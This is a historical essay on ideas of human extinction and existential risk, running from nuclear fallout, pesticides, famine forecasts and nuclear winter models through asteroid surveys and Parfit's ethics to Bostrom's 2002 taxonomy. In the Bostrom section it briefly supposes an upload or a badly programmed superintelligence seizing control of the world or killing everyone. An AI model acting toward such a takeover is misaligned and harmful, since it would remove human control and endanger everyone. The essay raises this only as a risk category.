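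The finest particles travelled round the world. The U.S. Weather Bureau tracked them with sheets of gummed film at a network of stations, and found that debris had reached the Americas by 7 and 8 March. By far the largest amounts came down in the tropics, between 10° south and 20° north. Torres writes that it was immediately obvious that if one explosion could scatter radioactivity so widely, a war might cover the earth with a deadly amount. The film showed how widely debris could spread, but instruments can detect radioactivity at levels far too low to kill anyone.

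Later figures suggest that worldwide fallout from a nuclear war would give the average person far less than a lethal dose of radiation. The United Nations estimates that all nuclear tests in the atmosphere had a combined yield of about 440 megatons and will give the average person a few millisieverts in total, about as much as natural sources give in a year or two. If the dose rises in proportion to the yield, a war of 10,000 megatons would give less than 100 millisieverts, while a lethal dose is several thousand within a short time. This rough calculation leaves out fallout near the targets, which could kill many millions. Nobody had these figures in 1954. Nuclear war is still counted among the dangers, but scientists who think it could cause extinction now mostly point to nuclear winter, in which soot in the atmosphere blocks sunlight and harvests collapse, rather than to fallout.

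Bravo also bears on the earlier question of igniting the atmosphere. Ord objects that wartime secrecy prevented outside review of the calculations, and that the physicists had a motive to find the bomb safe. Twelve years later, physicists with more time and more knowledge of fusion made a serious error in a somewhat similar calculation. Ord argues that the chance of a major error should have been below 1 per cent before anyone relied on the result. The comparison is not exact, because Bravo's designers were making their best guess, whereas Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately exaggerated the danger. But Bravo's designers left out a reaction, and exaggerating the known reactions does not protect against that.

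### From "universal death" to "omnicide"

In 1945, Bertrand Russell's worst case for nuclear war still left farming communities alive, but he changed his mind after the Bravo hydrogen bomb test. On 23 December 1954, he told a radio audience of about eight million that if many hydrogen bombs were used "there will be universal death", sudden for a fortunate minority and slow for everyone else. He still feared the collapse of civilisation, but now thought human extinction was possible too.

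The Russell-Einstein manifesto of July 1955, which Einstein signed shortly before his death, warns that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race". It describes universal death as something people fear rather than as a certainty, and acknowledges that nobody knows how widely the radioactive particles might spread. Another signatory, the geneticist Hermann Muller, had won a Nobel Prize for showing that radiation causes mutations. His expertise supported the manifesto on what fallout does to living things, but did not settle how much fallout a war would spread.

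The German philosopher Günther Anders wrote in 1956 that people had always known every individual would die, but that humanity as a whole had now become "killable". Three years later the theatre critic Kenneth Tynan coined the word "omnicide", which he defined as "the murder of everyone". The American philosopher John Somerville later adopted the term, and in 1983 he founded a group called International Philosophers for the Prevention of Nuclear Omnicide.

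"Omnicide" never became the general name for the subject, probably because its meaning is too narrow. It implies a killer, so it suits a deliberate war better than an accident and does not suit an asteroid at all. It also requires everyone to die, so it cannot cover a permanent collapse that leaves survivors. Somerville himself put "nuclear" in front of it, although his group also meant to work against other threats. "Genocide", which Raphael Lemkin had coined in 1944, had the further advantage of a United Nations convention that obliged governments to use it. These reasons are inferences from the word's meaning and history, since writers who preferred other terms seldom explained why. Torres still uses "omnicide" for the special case of extinction that people bring about.

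### Pesticides, famine and the limits to growth

In *Silent Spring* (1962), the marine biologist Rachel Carson explicitly added chemical pollution to the threat of nuclear war, calling it the central problem of the age "along with the possibility of the extinction of mankind by nuclear war". Others had written about soil erosion and overpopulation in the 1940s, in books that Beard and Torres describe as full of racial prejudice. Carson was more scientifically rigorous and proposed a definite policy of restricting pesticides such as DDT.

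The harm she described resembled that of fallout, because it came from invisible substances that spread widely, built up in the body and might damage heredity. One of her cases was Clear Lake in California, where the authorities treated the water with about 0.02 parts per million of DDD, a relative of DDT, to kill gnats. Plankton contained about 5 parts per million. The fat of dead grebes, which eat fish, contained up to 1,600 parts per million, or 80,000 times the concentration in the water.

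Carson was right that DDT harmed birds. It thins the eggshells of birds of prey, and by 1963 only 417 pairs of bald eagles were nesting in the United States outside Alaska. After the government banned most uses of DDT in 1972, the number rose to nearly 10,000 pairs by 2007. Her larger fear, that such chemicals could make the earth "unfit for all life", has not come true. It is hard to judge how much of that fear was justified, because people acted on her warning and restricted the chemicals.

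Paul and Anne Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) revived Thomas Malthus's 1798 argument that population tends to outgrow the food supply. The world's population was then growing by about 2 per cent a year, a rate at which it would double in about 35 years. The Ehrlichs predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did.

Famines in the 1970s killed a few million people. New varieties of wheat and rice raised harvests faster than the Ehrlichs had thought possible, and India's wheat crop grew from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Birth rates then fell, and the world now feeds more than twice as many people as in 1968. The Ehrlichs were wrong about how many people would die and wrong that nobody could prevent the deaths. Even the famines they predicted would have been a global catastrophe rather than an existential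 one.

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) was more careful. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote it for the Club of Rome, an organisation of scientists, economists and officials. The team used World3, a computer model of how population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources affect one another, and concluded that the world would reach the limits to growth within a hundred years if existing trends continued.

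The argument depends on how quickly exponential growth uses up even a large supply. If a resource would last *s* years at today's rate of use, but use grows at a rate *r*, it lasts only

*t* = ln(*rs* + 1)/*r* years.

*The Limits to Growth* uses chromium as an example. Known reserves would have lasted 420 years at the 1970 rate of use, but only 95 if use grew by 2.6 per cent a year. Even five times the reserves would have lasted only 154 years at that growth rate. In the model's standard run, industry has to spend more and more of its capital on extracting scarce resources until it can no longer maintain itself. Output and food production fall during the 21st century, and population follows. With twice the resources, growth lasts longer and pollution causes the collapse instead. Humanity survives in these runs, although billions of people die.

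Recent comparisons with real data have supported World3 more than its reputation would suggest. In 2021 Gaya Herrington compared four of its scenarios with real data. The two that fitted best were one with doubled resources, which ends in collapse, and one with rapid technological progress, in which growth stops but the decline is milder. In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model to fit data up to 2022, and it still produced a collapse, with somewhat later and higher peaks. These results are weak evidence that a collapse is coming, because scenarios with very different endings look much alike while nearly everything is still growing. Economists have objected since the 1970s that the model leaves out prices, which rise when a material becomes scarce and lead people to use less of it or find a substitute.

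### One cause, one disaster

Most of these scientists studied how one cause could lead to one disaster, which Beard and Torres call the etiological approach, after the medical term for the study of causes. In the case of fallout, explosions above ground put particles into the air that then enter people's bodies. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to prevent this by testing only underground. World3 was an exception because no single cause could be removed to prevent collapse in the model, since relieving a shortage of resources can lead to a collapse through pollution. Researchers on existential risk returned to this kind of thinking only decades later.

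These scientists' attention to causes also affected which measures they supported. According to Beard and Torres, they often opposed civil defence and famine relief, partly because such measures might not work and partly because they feared that protecting people from disasters would weaken the case for preventing them.

The institutions they founded have outlasted many of their forecasts. Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat followed up the manifesto in 1957 with the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War could talk. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) credits Pugwash with vital background work for the test ban of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. By 1972, Pugwash had extended its work from nuclear weapons to biological ones.

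Veterans of the bomb project started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945. Two years later the artist Martyl Langsdorf, who was married to one of them, drew the Doomsday Clock for its cover, with the hands at seven minutes to midnight. The editor moved them closer after the first Soviet test in 1949, and to two minutes in 1953. Beard and Bronson give the 1949 setting as three minutes, Beard and Torres as five. The hands were furthest from midnight in 1991, at 17 minutes. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 they stayed at seven, because the *Bulletin* did not adjust the clock from day to day. The clock shows a group's judgement of the general trend, and its minutes can't be converted into a probability.

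In January 2026 the *Bulletin* set the clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. The University of Chicago's *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) reports that this was four seconds closer than the year before. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) still lists nuclear weapons first, followed by climate change, biological threats and artificial intelligence. The biological threats include "mirror life", hypothetical bacteria built from mirror images of natural molecules, which might escape the defences of every living thing. The statement also describes the spread of autocracy as making all these dangers harder to reverse, though not as an existential threat in itself. It calls the dangers "existential risks", a term that became common only after 2002. Midnight now stands for any global catastrophe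 that technology might cause.

Beard and Torres regard *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979), by the biochemist and science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, as the first non-fiction book on possible existential catastrophes. Asimov sorted them by how much they would destroy, from the whole universe down through the sun, the earth and human life to civilisation alone. His categories covered both the 1850s idea of heat death and the 1950s fear of nuclear war.

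## 1980 to 2001: asteroids, nuclear winter and the moral argument

In the late 1970s, the geologist Walter Alvarez wanted to know how long a layer of clay, about a centimetre thick, had taken to form in the limestone of a gorge near Gubbio in Italy. The rock below the clay is full of plankton shells from the age of the dinosaurs, and most of those species are missing from the rock above. Alvarez worked with his father Luis, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, and the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel, and they decided to measure the clay's iridium. Most of the earth's iridium probably sank into the core, so the little in deep-sea sediment comes largely from meteorite dust, which settles at a roughly steady rate. A layer that formed slowly should therefore contain more iridium.

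### The iridium layer and the missing crater

In *Extraterrestrial Cause for the Cretaceous-Tertiary Extinction*, Alvarez, Alvarez and colleagues (1980) reported far more iridium than they expected in clay from the time of the extinction. It was about 30 times the background level in Italy, 160 times in Denmark and 20 times in New Zealand. They first suspected a nearby exploding star. Such a star should also have left plutonium-244, and its iridium would probably have had a different mix of isotopes. They found no plutonium-244, and the isotopes matched ordinary iridium to within 1.5 per cent, so the source was almost certainly inside the solar system.

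An asteroid would explain the iridium, and the amount of iridium gives the asteroid's size:

*M* = *sA*/(*fk*)

Here *s* is the mass of iridium per square centimetre of the layer, *A* is the surface area of the earth, *f* is the proportion of iridium in a typical meteorite, and *k* is the share of the debris that reached the stratosphere and spread worldwide. For *k* they used 22 per cent, the figure for the eruption of Krakatoa in 1883, because they had no better estimate. The Italian clay implied an asteroid 6.6 kilometres across, and the Danish clay implied one 14 kilometres across. They combined these results with other estimates to get a diameter of about 10 kilometres, give or take 4.

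"Extraterrestrial Cause for the Cretaceous-Tertiary Extinction" (1980) also used Krakatoa to work out how the asteroid might have killed. It assumed that Krakatoa's dust, which stayed in the stratosphere for more than two years, dimmed the sun by about 3 per cent. An impact would raise roughly a thousand times as much dust. If each Krakatoa's worth lets 97 per cent of the light through, a thousand let through 0.97¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than a trillionth. Real dust also reflects and scatters light, so more would get through, and the ground might have received about a tenth as much light as a full moon gives. Plants and plankton would have stopped growing, and the animals that depended on them would have starved. No land vertebrate heavier than about 25 kilograms is known to have survived.

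The editor of *Science*, which published the paper, told Alvarez and colleagues that he had already published several explanations of this extinction, so all but one had to be wrong. Most geologists and palaeontologists responded with "instant ridicule and derision", according to the palaeontologist Michael Benton, quoted in Discover's *The Day Everything Died*. Some of the resistance came from Lyell's rule against worldwide disasters, but there were also good objections. In New Mexico, the last dinosaur fossils seemed to be younger than the plankton extinction. Alvarez and colleagues acknowledged this and predicted that the dating would prove wrong. Other scientists pointed to enormous volcanic eruptions in India at about the same time. Nobody could find the crater, which should have been about 200 kilometres wide.

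Geophysicists working for Mexico's state oil company had noticed a huge ring buried under the Yucatán Peninsula and reported it at a conference in 1981, but few impact specialists heard about it. In 1990 and 1991 other researchers connected the ring, now called the Chicxulub crater, with the extinction. The crater is about 180 kilometres across and 66 million years old. According to Beard and Torres, it convinced scientists that global catastrophes had happened and could happen again. Some geologists still think that the Indian eruptions contributed to the extinction.

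Impacts were compatible even with Lyell's method, because astronomers can observe asteroids today. In 1980 they estimated that about 700 asteroids more than a kilometre wide cross the earth's orbit. Each would hit the earth about once in 200 million years, so one of the 700 should hit about every 300,000 years. Larger asteroids are rarer, and Alvarez and colleagues used a figure of one impact every 100 million years for asteroids 10 kilometres wide. This work revived the calculation Laplace had begun in 1796, using asteroid counts instead of guesses about comets.

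### From dust to smoke

The impact mattered to people who studied nuclear war because of the dust it raised. Its size was not comparable, since a 10-kilometre asteroid releases thousands of times as much energy as all the world's nuclear weapons. Earlier thinking about dust relied on volcanoes. A 1975 American government booklet, *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War* (online at Atomic Archive), concluded that the dust from a 10,000-megaton war would probably not change the climate much, because no volcanic eruption had caused a worldwide catastrophe. The Alvarez hypothesis showed that the recorded eruptions might be too small a sample to support that conclusion.

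The booklet's reasoning also left out smoke. In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that fires after a nuclear war would fill the air with smoke. Soot absorbs sunlight much more strongly than mineral dust, so a smaller mass can darken the ground. The sunlight also heats the soot and the air around it, making them rise. In the stratosphere, above about 10 to 15 kilometres, no rain washes the soot out, so it can stay for years.

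By then Brian Toon, Richard Turco, Thomas Ackerman and James Pollack had modelled the Alvarez dust cloud. They found that the grains would clump and fall within months rather than years. With the astronomer Carl Sagan, who had studied the atmosphere of Mars, they applied similar methods to nuclear war and published *Nuclear winter* in *Science* in December 1983. Their main case was a war of 5,000 megatons between the United States and the Soviet Union, in which more than 10,000 explosions put over 200 million tonnes of smoke into the air. Smoke and dust would circle the earth within two weeks and cut sunlight to a few per cent of normal. Land temperatures would fall to between −15 and −25 °C, even in summer. A war of only 100 megatons could have a similar effect if all the bombs fell on city centres.

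Those temperatures came from a one-dimensional model, which represents the atmosphere as a single column of air. The model had no winds, seasons or coastlines, so it left out the oceans' warming effect on land. It also represented only crudely how rain removes smoke. The five scientists acknowledged that their results were imprecise.

In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, Sagan (1983) argued that both superpowers should cut their arsenals to a small percentage of their size at the time, below the level that could cause a nuclear winter. According to *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), the Pentagon agreed in its 1985 assessment for Congress that nuclear war must never happen, but rejected the idea that fear of the climatic effects would restrain Soviet leaders and allow the United States to relax its own deterrent.

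### Winter or autumn?

Three-dimensional models soon produced milder results. Thompson and Schneider (1986), in *Nuclear winter reappraised*, found that winds carrying heat from the oceans would limit the cooling to roughly 10 °C in summer, and to much less for a war in winter. They compared the result to autumn. They thought the cold was extremely unlikely to cause human extinction, but they still expected famine far from the fighting, because a few cold nights in the growing season can destroy a rice crop.

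Critics who disliked the politics of nuclear winter treated this correction as a refutation. Sagan had written that apocalyptic predictions need unusually good evidence. Seitz (1986) quoted that sentence against him in *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, published in the Wall Street Journal, and declared the theory dead, along with the "Population Bomb". In 1991 Sagan damaged his case by warning that smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells might disrupt the climate of South Asia. The smoke stayed too low to spread far before rain removed it.

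Research on nuclear winter nearly stopped after the Cold War and resumed in 2007, when scientists used modern climate models to simulate a nuclear war between India and Pakistan. Scouras and colleagues review most of the results below.

| Simulated war | Modelled by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union, 5,000 megatons | Turco and others, 1983 | Land at about −20 °C after a month |
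| United States and Russia | University scientists, late 2000s | 7 to 8 °C of cooling for years, still 4 °C after a decade |
| India and Pakistan | University and civilian scientists, 2014 | 1.1 °C of cooling in the first year, 1.6 °C at the worst |
| India and Pakistan | Los Alamos, 2018 | Modest changes for a few years, no nuclear winter |
| India and Pakistan | Livermore, 2020 | More cooling than Los Alamos found, but shorter than in the 2014 study |
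| Ukraine–Russia border | University of Exeter, 2026 | About 1 °C of cooling in the Northern Hemisphere in the first year |

The Los Alamos group simulated the same war as the 2014 study, with the same climate model, but disagreed with it about the fires. A city with enough fuel can produce a firestorm, in which a single column of rising air draws in wind from every side and the heat can push soot into the stratosphere. Most of the soot from weaker fires stays lower, where rain removes it. Nobody has good measurements of how much fuel a modern city holds or how that fuel burns after a blast has turned the city to rubble.

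Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies predict severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons question it. Livermore is one of those laboratories, but its result falls between the other two, so institutional interest cannot explain all of the difference. The fuel assumptions can explain much of it.

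Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, for an independent review. Their report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), lists uncertainties at every step from the choice of targets to the failure of harvests, and notes that they accumulate. The committee ran no models of its own. It also found that many earlier studies had assumed wars with tens of thousands of powerful warheads, more than today's stockpiles could supply. The largest scenario it proposed uses 2,000 warheads. A United Nations panel is carrying out a separate assessment, which Ross expects in 2027. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) describes that assessment as still under way in November 2026.

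### What happened to fallout

Nuclear winter was added to the list of dangers, and fallout remained on it. The paper *Nuclear winter* estimated that people in the northern mid-latitudes, far from any target, could receive up to 50 rads of radiation from outside the body and probably at least as much from inside it. The total, about 1,000 millisieverts, is perhaps a quarter of a lethal dose. Sagan listed smoke, dust, fallout and damage to the ozone layer as effects of the same war.

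Nuclear winter, however, has largely replaced fallout as an extinction mechanism. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), which announces a lecture by Toon at Stanford, gives rough proportions for deaths in a large nuclear war. Blast and fire could kill hundreds of millions of people, and fallout about a tenth as many. Cold, famine and the breakdown of society could kill up to ten times as many as blast and fire, a number approaching the world's population.

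Some researchers now study fallout and nuclear winter together. The University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* describes a simulation in which radioactive particles travel on the soot, and about 40 per cent of the long-lived material comes down in the Southern Hemisphere. This helps to show where fallout would go, but it cannot settle the dispute about nuclear winter, which is over whether the soot would reach the stratosphere. The simulation began with five million tonnes of soot already there, according to the abstract of *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe*.

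Even a severe nuclear winter might leave survivors. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, argues that nuclear war is clearly a global catastrophic risk but not an existential one. Luke Oman, a climate scientist who worked on the 2007 studies, estimated a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 chance that their worst case would kill everyone. He reasoned from the eruption of Toba, a volcano in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago, which was far larger than any in recorded history. Humans lived through it with stone tools, and our ancestors must have lived through many similar eruptions. But the comparison is less reassuring because volcanoes mostly emit sulphur, which reflects sunlight and falls out sooner than soot, and because people today depend on farming and trade, as Stone Age hunters did not.

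### How astronomers reduced the risk from asteroids

In July 1994 telescopes all over the world watched pieces of a comet hit Jupiter and leave dark marks as wide as the earth. Four years later NASA committed to finding, within a decade, 90 per cent of the near-earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide. Astronomers photograph the same patch of sky several times a night, look for points that move against the stars, and calculate their orbits for the next hundred years or so. They had passed the target by 2011, and none of the large asteroids they have found is on course to hit the earth in the next century.

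In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord shows what this did to the estimated risk. In an average century, the chance that an asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres wide hits the earth is about 1 in 6,000. Astronomers have found about 95 per cent of these asteroids and ruled them out for the coming century, so only the other 5 per cent still count:

1/6,000 × 0.05 = 1/120,000

For asteroids more than 10 kilometres wide, the estimate falls from 1 in 1.5 million to less than 1 in 150 million. Most of these impacts would not kill everyone, so the risk of extinction is lower still.

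Asteroid surveys reduced the part of the risk that came from not knowing where the asteroids were, and they would give astronomers time to act if they found a dangerous one. In 2022 NASA showed that deflection can work by crashing a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos, which shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour. Surveys help less with comets from the outer solar system, which may appear only months before they arrive. Astronomers have found fewer than half of the asteroids wider than 140 metres, which could devastate a country but not the world. Sagan and the astronomer Steven Ostro pointed out in 1994 that anyone able to push an asteroid away from the earth could also push one towards it, and they considered this misuse more likely than a natural impact.

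### How much worse is extinction?

Sagan also estimated how many future lives a nuclear war might prevent. He calculated that some 500 trillion people were still to come if humanity lasted another 10 million years, with a steady population of about 5 billion and lives of about 100 years. Beard and Torres cite this as an early attempt to quantify humanity's future. It assumes that the loss of people who would never exist should matter, which philosophers had long debated.

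The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick had given one answer in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He argued that a utilitarian should maximise the number of people multiplied by their average happiness. Adding happy people can therefore be as good as making existing people happier. So if life is happy on balance, a utilitarian would consider it the "greatest of conceivable crimes" for everyone to refuse to have children. Nobody would die early, so the only wrong would be that happy people were never born.

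Jonathan Schell, a writer for the *New Yorker*, came to the subject through the nuclear arms race. In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), published before the work on nuclear winter, he argued that a war might kill everyone, relying heavily on damage to the ozone layer. He distinguished the deaths of billions of people from a "second death", the end of all future generations. He thought the prospect of extinction also harmed the living, because marriage, art and politics make sense partly as contributions to a world that outlasts us. Sagan complained that policymakers had dismissed such books as disreputable.

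Schell admitted that extinction was uncertain, but argued that any chance of it was intolerable because "a fraction of infinity is still infinity". By that reasoning, a 1 per cent chance of extinction is as bad as a 50 per cent chance, and there is no reason to prefer a policy that reduces the risk from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. Assuming a very large but finite future, as Sagan did, avoids this problem.

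The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the question its best-known form at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people.
3. A nuclear war that kills 100 per cent.

Parfit compared three outcomes, each worse than the one before: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the 99 per cent war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater". The earth would remain habitable for at least a billion years, and civilisation was only a few thousand years old, so nearly all of human history might lie ahead. Survivors of the 99 per cent war could eventually have that history, whereas a war that killed everyone would end it.

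To see what the argument depends on, let *D* be the number of people alive, *F* the number who would live later if civilisation lasts, and *r* the chance that the survivors of the 99 per cent war recover that future. If each life counts equally, the losses are:

- from peace to the 99 per cent war: 0.99*D* + (1 − *r*)*F*
- from the 99 per cent war to extinction: 0.01*D* + *rF*

In 1984 *D* was about 4.8 billion. If *F* is Sagan's 500 trillion and recovery is certain, the second loss is about a hundred thousand times the first. But if recovery is less likely than not, the first loss is greater, because the 99 per cent war would probably already have destroyed humanity's future. Parfit's ranking therefore depends on an empirical claim that survivors would recover, as well as on a moral claim about future people.

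The main reply rejects the moral claim. As Beard and Torres note, the philosopher Jan Narveson held that utilitarians are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". On this view an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. People who never exist miss nothing and have no claim to be created, so *F* drops out of both lines. Going from the 99 per cent war to extinction then adds 48 million deaths, which is terrible but only about a hundredth of the number killed in the 99 per cent war. Anyone who accepts this still has the ordinary reasons to prevent extinction, since it would kill everybody.

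Parfit objected to this kind of view with the non-identity problem. Suppose that we use up the world's resources and leave people two centuries from now much poorer. Our choice also changes who meets whom and when they conceive children, so those people would never have existed if we had been more careful. If their lives are still worth living, we have made nobody worse off, yet most of us think we have done something wrong. It is also hard to explain, on Narveson's view, why a possible child's misery is a reason against having it if its happiness would be no reason in favour.

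Sidgwick's view has its own awkward result, which Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. If only total happiness matters, a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than billions of people with excellent lives. Parfit looked for a theory that avoided all these problems and admitted he had not found one. But he also gave a second reason for his comparison of the wars, which was that extinction would cut short the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. A person could value these without wanting the largest possible total of happiness.

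In 2019 the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked members of the public to make Parfit's comparison, without specifying a nuclear war. As Parfit had expected, only about a quarter thought the difference between near-extinction and extinction was the greater one. When told that the survivors' civilisation would become far better than ours, about three-quarters did. Many people may therefore disagree with Parfit because they doubt that the future will be good, rather than because they think possible people don't count.

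Parfit and Schell kept the older reason for preventing human extinction, the deaths of people now alive, and added the loss of future generations. In Parfit's comparison, the death of 99 per cent of people is still a disaster, and Schell spent much of his book on what a nuclear war would do to the living. Bostrom later gave the loss of future generations a much larger role.

### Leslie and the doomsday argument

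The Canadian philosopher John Leslie brought the dangers and the ethics together in *The End of the World: The Science and Ethics of Human Extinction* (1996). He discussed nuclear war, disease, pollution, asteroids, nanotechnology, computers and experiments in high-energy physics, and argued that we have a duty to keep humanity going. He guessed that humanity had about a 70 per cent chance of surviving the next five centuries. He spent much of the book defending the doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter had devised in the early 1980s. According to this argument, we should expect extinction sooner than the known dangers suggest.

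Imagine that only two futures are possible. Either 200 billion people will ever live, or 200 trillion will. After studying all the dangers, you give the short future a 5 per cent chance. You then consider that you are roughly the hundred-billionth person to be born. If you treat yourself as a random draw from everyone who ever lives, your chance of having exactly that position is 1 in 200 billion in the short future and 1 in 200 trillion in the long one, a thousand times smaller. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the short future rises to

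(0.05 × 1,000) / (0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95) ≈ 98 per cent.

The argument directly affects Parfit's comparison because it lowers the expected number of people who ever live from 190 trillion to about 4 trillion. It starts from an existing estimate of the risk, and Leslie emphasised that people could still lower that estimate by making the world safer.

Many philosophers distrust the argument, but they disagree about where it fails. Dennis Dieks replied in 1992 that your existence is evidence for a long future, because you were a thousand times as likely to be born if a thousand times as many people ever live. This exactly cancels the shift and returns the probability to 5 per cent. But the same reasoning would make us nearly certain of any theory on which the universe contains enormously more people, before anyone had tested it. Others object to the random draw because it is unclear whether it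 should include Neanderthals or our distant descendants, and the answer changes the result. Leslie himself accepted that the argument is weaker if the laws of physics do not already determine how many people will live.

Leslie's list also had a category he called risks from philosophy. It included religious expectations of the end of the world, the pessimism of Arthur Schopenhauer, and negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering matters most, which might seem to recommend painlessly killing everyone. Leslie also counted as a danger the view that only people who already exist, or will exist anyway, have moral weight, which is very close to Narveson's reply. Bostrom's 2002 list had no such category, and neither did the collection that Bostrom and Ćirković edited in 2008. Beard and Torres describe that collection's chapters as divided between nature, unintended consequences and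 hostile acts. Leslie's category had dealt with the reasons someone might have for committing a hostile act.

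## Bostrom's 2002 definition, from extinction to lost potential

In April 2001 Nick Bostrom, then teaching at Yale, spoke in Palo Alto at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Bangs, Whimpers, Shrieks, and Crunches* (2015) gives the talk's subtitle as "How Things Could Go Horribly Wrong". The resulting paper, Bostrom (2002), *Existential Risks*, owes a good deal to John Leslie. Leslie commented on a draft, and Bostrom called his book excellent and cited it on nuclear war, mass extinctions and the doomsday argument. The paper's 104 references do not include Parfit, Schell or Sagan. Bostrom may have known their arguments through Leslie, but the paper does not mention that philosophers had been comparing extinction with lesser disasters for decades.

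### Scope and intensity

Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they threaten (scope) and how badly they affect each person (intensity). If an endurable risk comes true, its victims can recover or find a way to cope, however great the damage. A terminal risk kills its victims or permanently cripples them.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of your car | Death |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
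| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom counts some outcomes as terminal even when the victims survive. His examples for one person include severe brain damage and life imprisonment, and his example for a whole people is permanent enslavement. A prisoner serving a life sentence may be in good health but has lost the life they hoped to lead. Bostrom applied the same idea to humanity, defining an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

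Earlier writers had also worried about the collapse of civilisation, but they usually ranked it below extinction. In Asimov's scheme it was the mildest kind of catastrophe. Bostrom put permanent collapse in the same cell of the grid as extinction. On his view it can be nearly as bad, though he did not say that the two are equally bad. If the future after a collapse had a hundredth of the value of the future it replaced, the collapse would destroy 99 per cent of that value, and extinction would destroy all of it.

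The third dimension is probability, which Bostrom measured by the best estimate people can make at the time. He therefore called the first atomic bomb test the first man-made existential risk. The test could never have set the air on fire, but the physicists could not be sure of that beforehand. Nuclear war likewise counts as long as nobody can be sure that humanity would survive and recover. Few dangers are certain to be harmless, so this rule alone would include almost all of them. Bostrom also left out several that he thought too unlikely, such as supervolcanoes and nearby exploding stars.

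### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom divided existential risks into four classes. He took their names from T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men", in which the world ends "not with a bang but a whimper", and from the title of a book on relativity by the philosopher John Earman.

A bang is a fairly sudden extinction, either accidental or deliberate. One of Bostrom's examples is an engineered virus. Australian researchers developing a contraceptive for mice had recently altered the mousepox virus and found that it killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. Mousepox does not affect people, but a similar change might make smallpox deadlier, and the researchers had published their results.

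In a crunch, people survive but never reach posthumanity, Bostrom's word for a society of beings with much greater abilities and much longer lives than ours. If an industrial civilisation used up the coal, oil and ores that are easy to reach, and a disaster then destroyed its technology, the survivors might be unable to rebuild without the deposits their ancestors started with. Bostrom added that they would have a better chance if records of the old technology survived.

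A shriek is a posthuman future that contains only a narrow part of what would have been possible and desirable. For example, Bostrom imagined an "upload", a human mind transferred to a computer. It could run faster than a brain, add more hardware, and use its growing intelligence to improve itself further. If this happened quickly, one upload might become far more powerful than everyone else, stop others from following it, and arrange the world to suit itself.

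Whimpers are slower disasters, in which a posthuman civilisation arises but the things we value gradually disappear from it. In an appendix, Bostrom described how evolution might cause this. Uploads and machine minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so they would evolve much faster than people do. Some would be "hobbyists", who spend part of their resources on things they enjoy, while others would spend everything on growth. If two populations start equal and one grows by 2 per cent a year and the other by 1 per cent, the faster one is about 19,000 times as large after a thousand years. The hobbyists would therefore shrink to a tiny minority, or die out if nobody protected their property.

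A government could tax the others to support the hobbyists, but it would lose out to any rival that did not. Bostrom concluded that the only remedy might be a "singleton", a single agent at the highest level of organisation, such as a democratic world government. But he also thought a world government could cause an existential catastrophe, and listed a misguided one as a possible crunch and a repressive one as a possible shriek.

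Because Bostrom sorted risks by outcome, one cause can appear in several classes. A badly programmed superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any person, is a bang if it kills everyone and a shriek if it imposes its faulty goals on a posthuman world. But the machine might itself count as intelligent life that originated on earth, in which case killing everyone would not make such life extinct. LessWrong's *Existential risk* quotes a later explanation by the Future of Humanity Institute that "humanity" here does not mean *Homo sapiens*, so our replacement by intelligent machines could be an existential catastrophe but need not be.

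### What the definition took in and what it left out

Bostrom's broader definition still covered most of the older extinction scenarios, and he classed them as bangs, including nuclear war, asteroid impacts and natural pandemics. Some older fears that did not involve extinction became crunches. *The Limits to Growth* had warned about resource depletion, and Bostrom used Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* to illustrate a stable society that has stopped developing.

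The eugenicists' fear of degeneration also reappeared, under the heading "dysgenic pressures". Bostrom considered the possibility that humanity would become less intelligent if its most gifted members had fewer children, which a definition limited to extinction would have excluded. He gave this little weight because IQ scores had risen throughout the 20th century, evolution is slow, and he expected parents to be able to choose their children's genes long before any such decline mattered.

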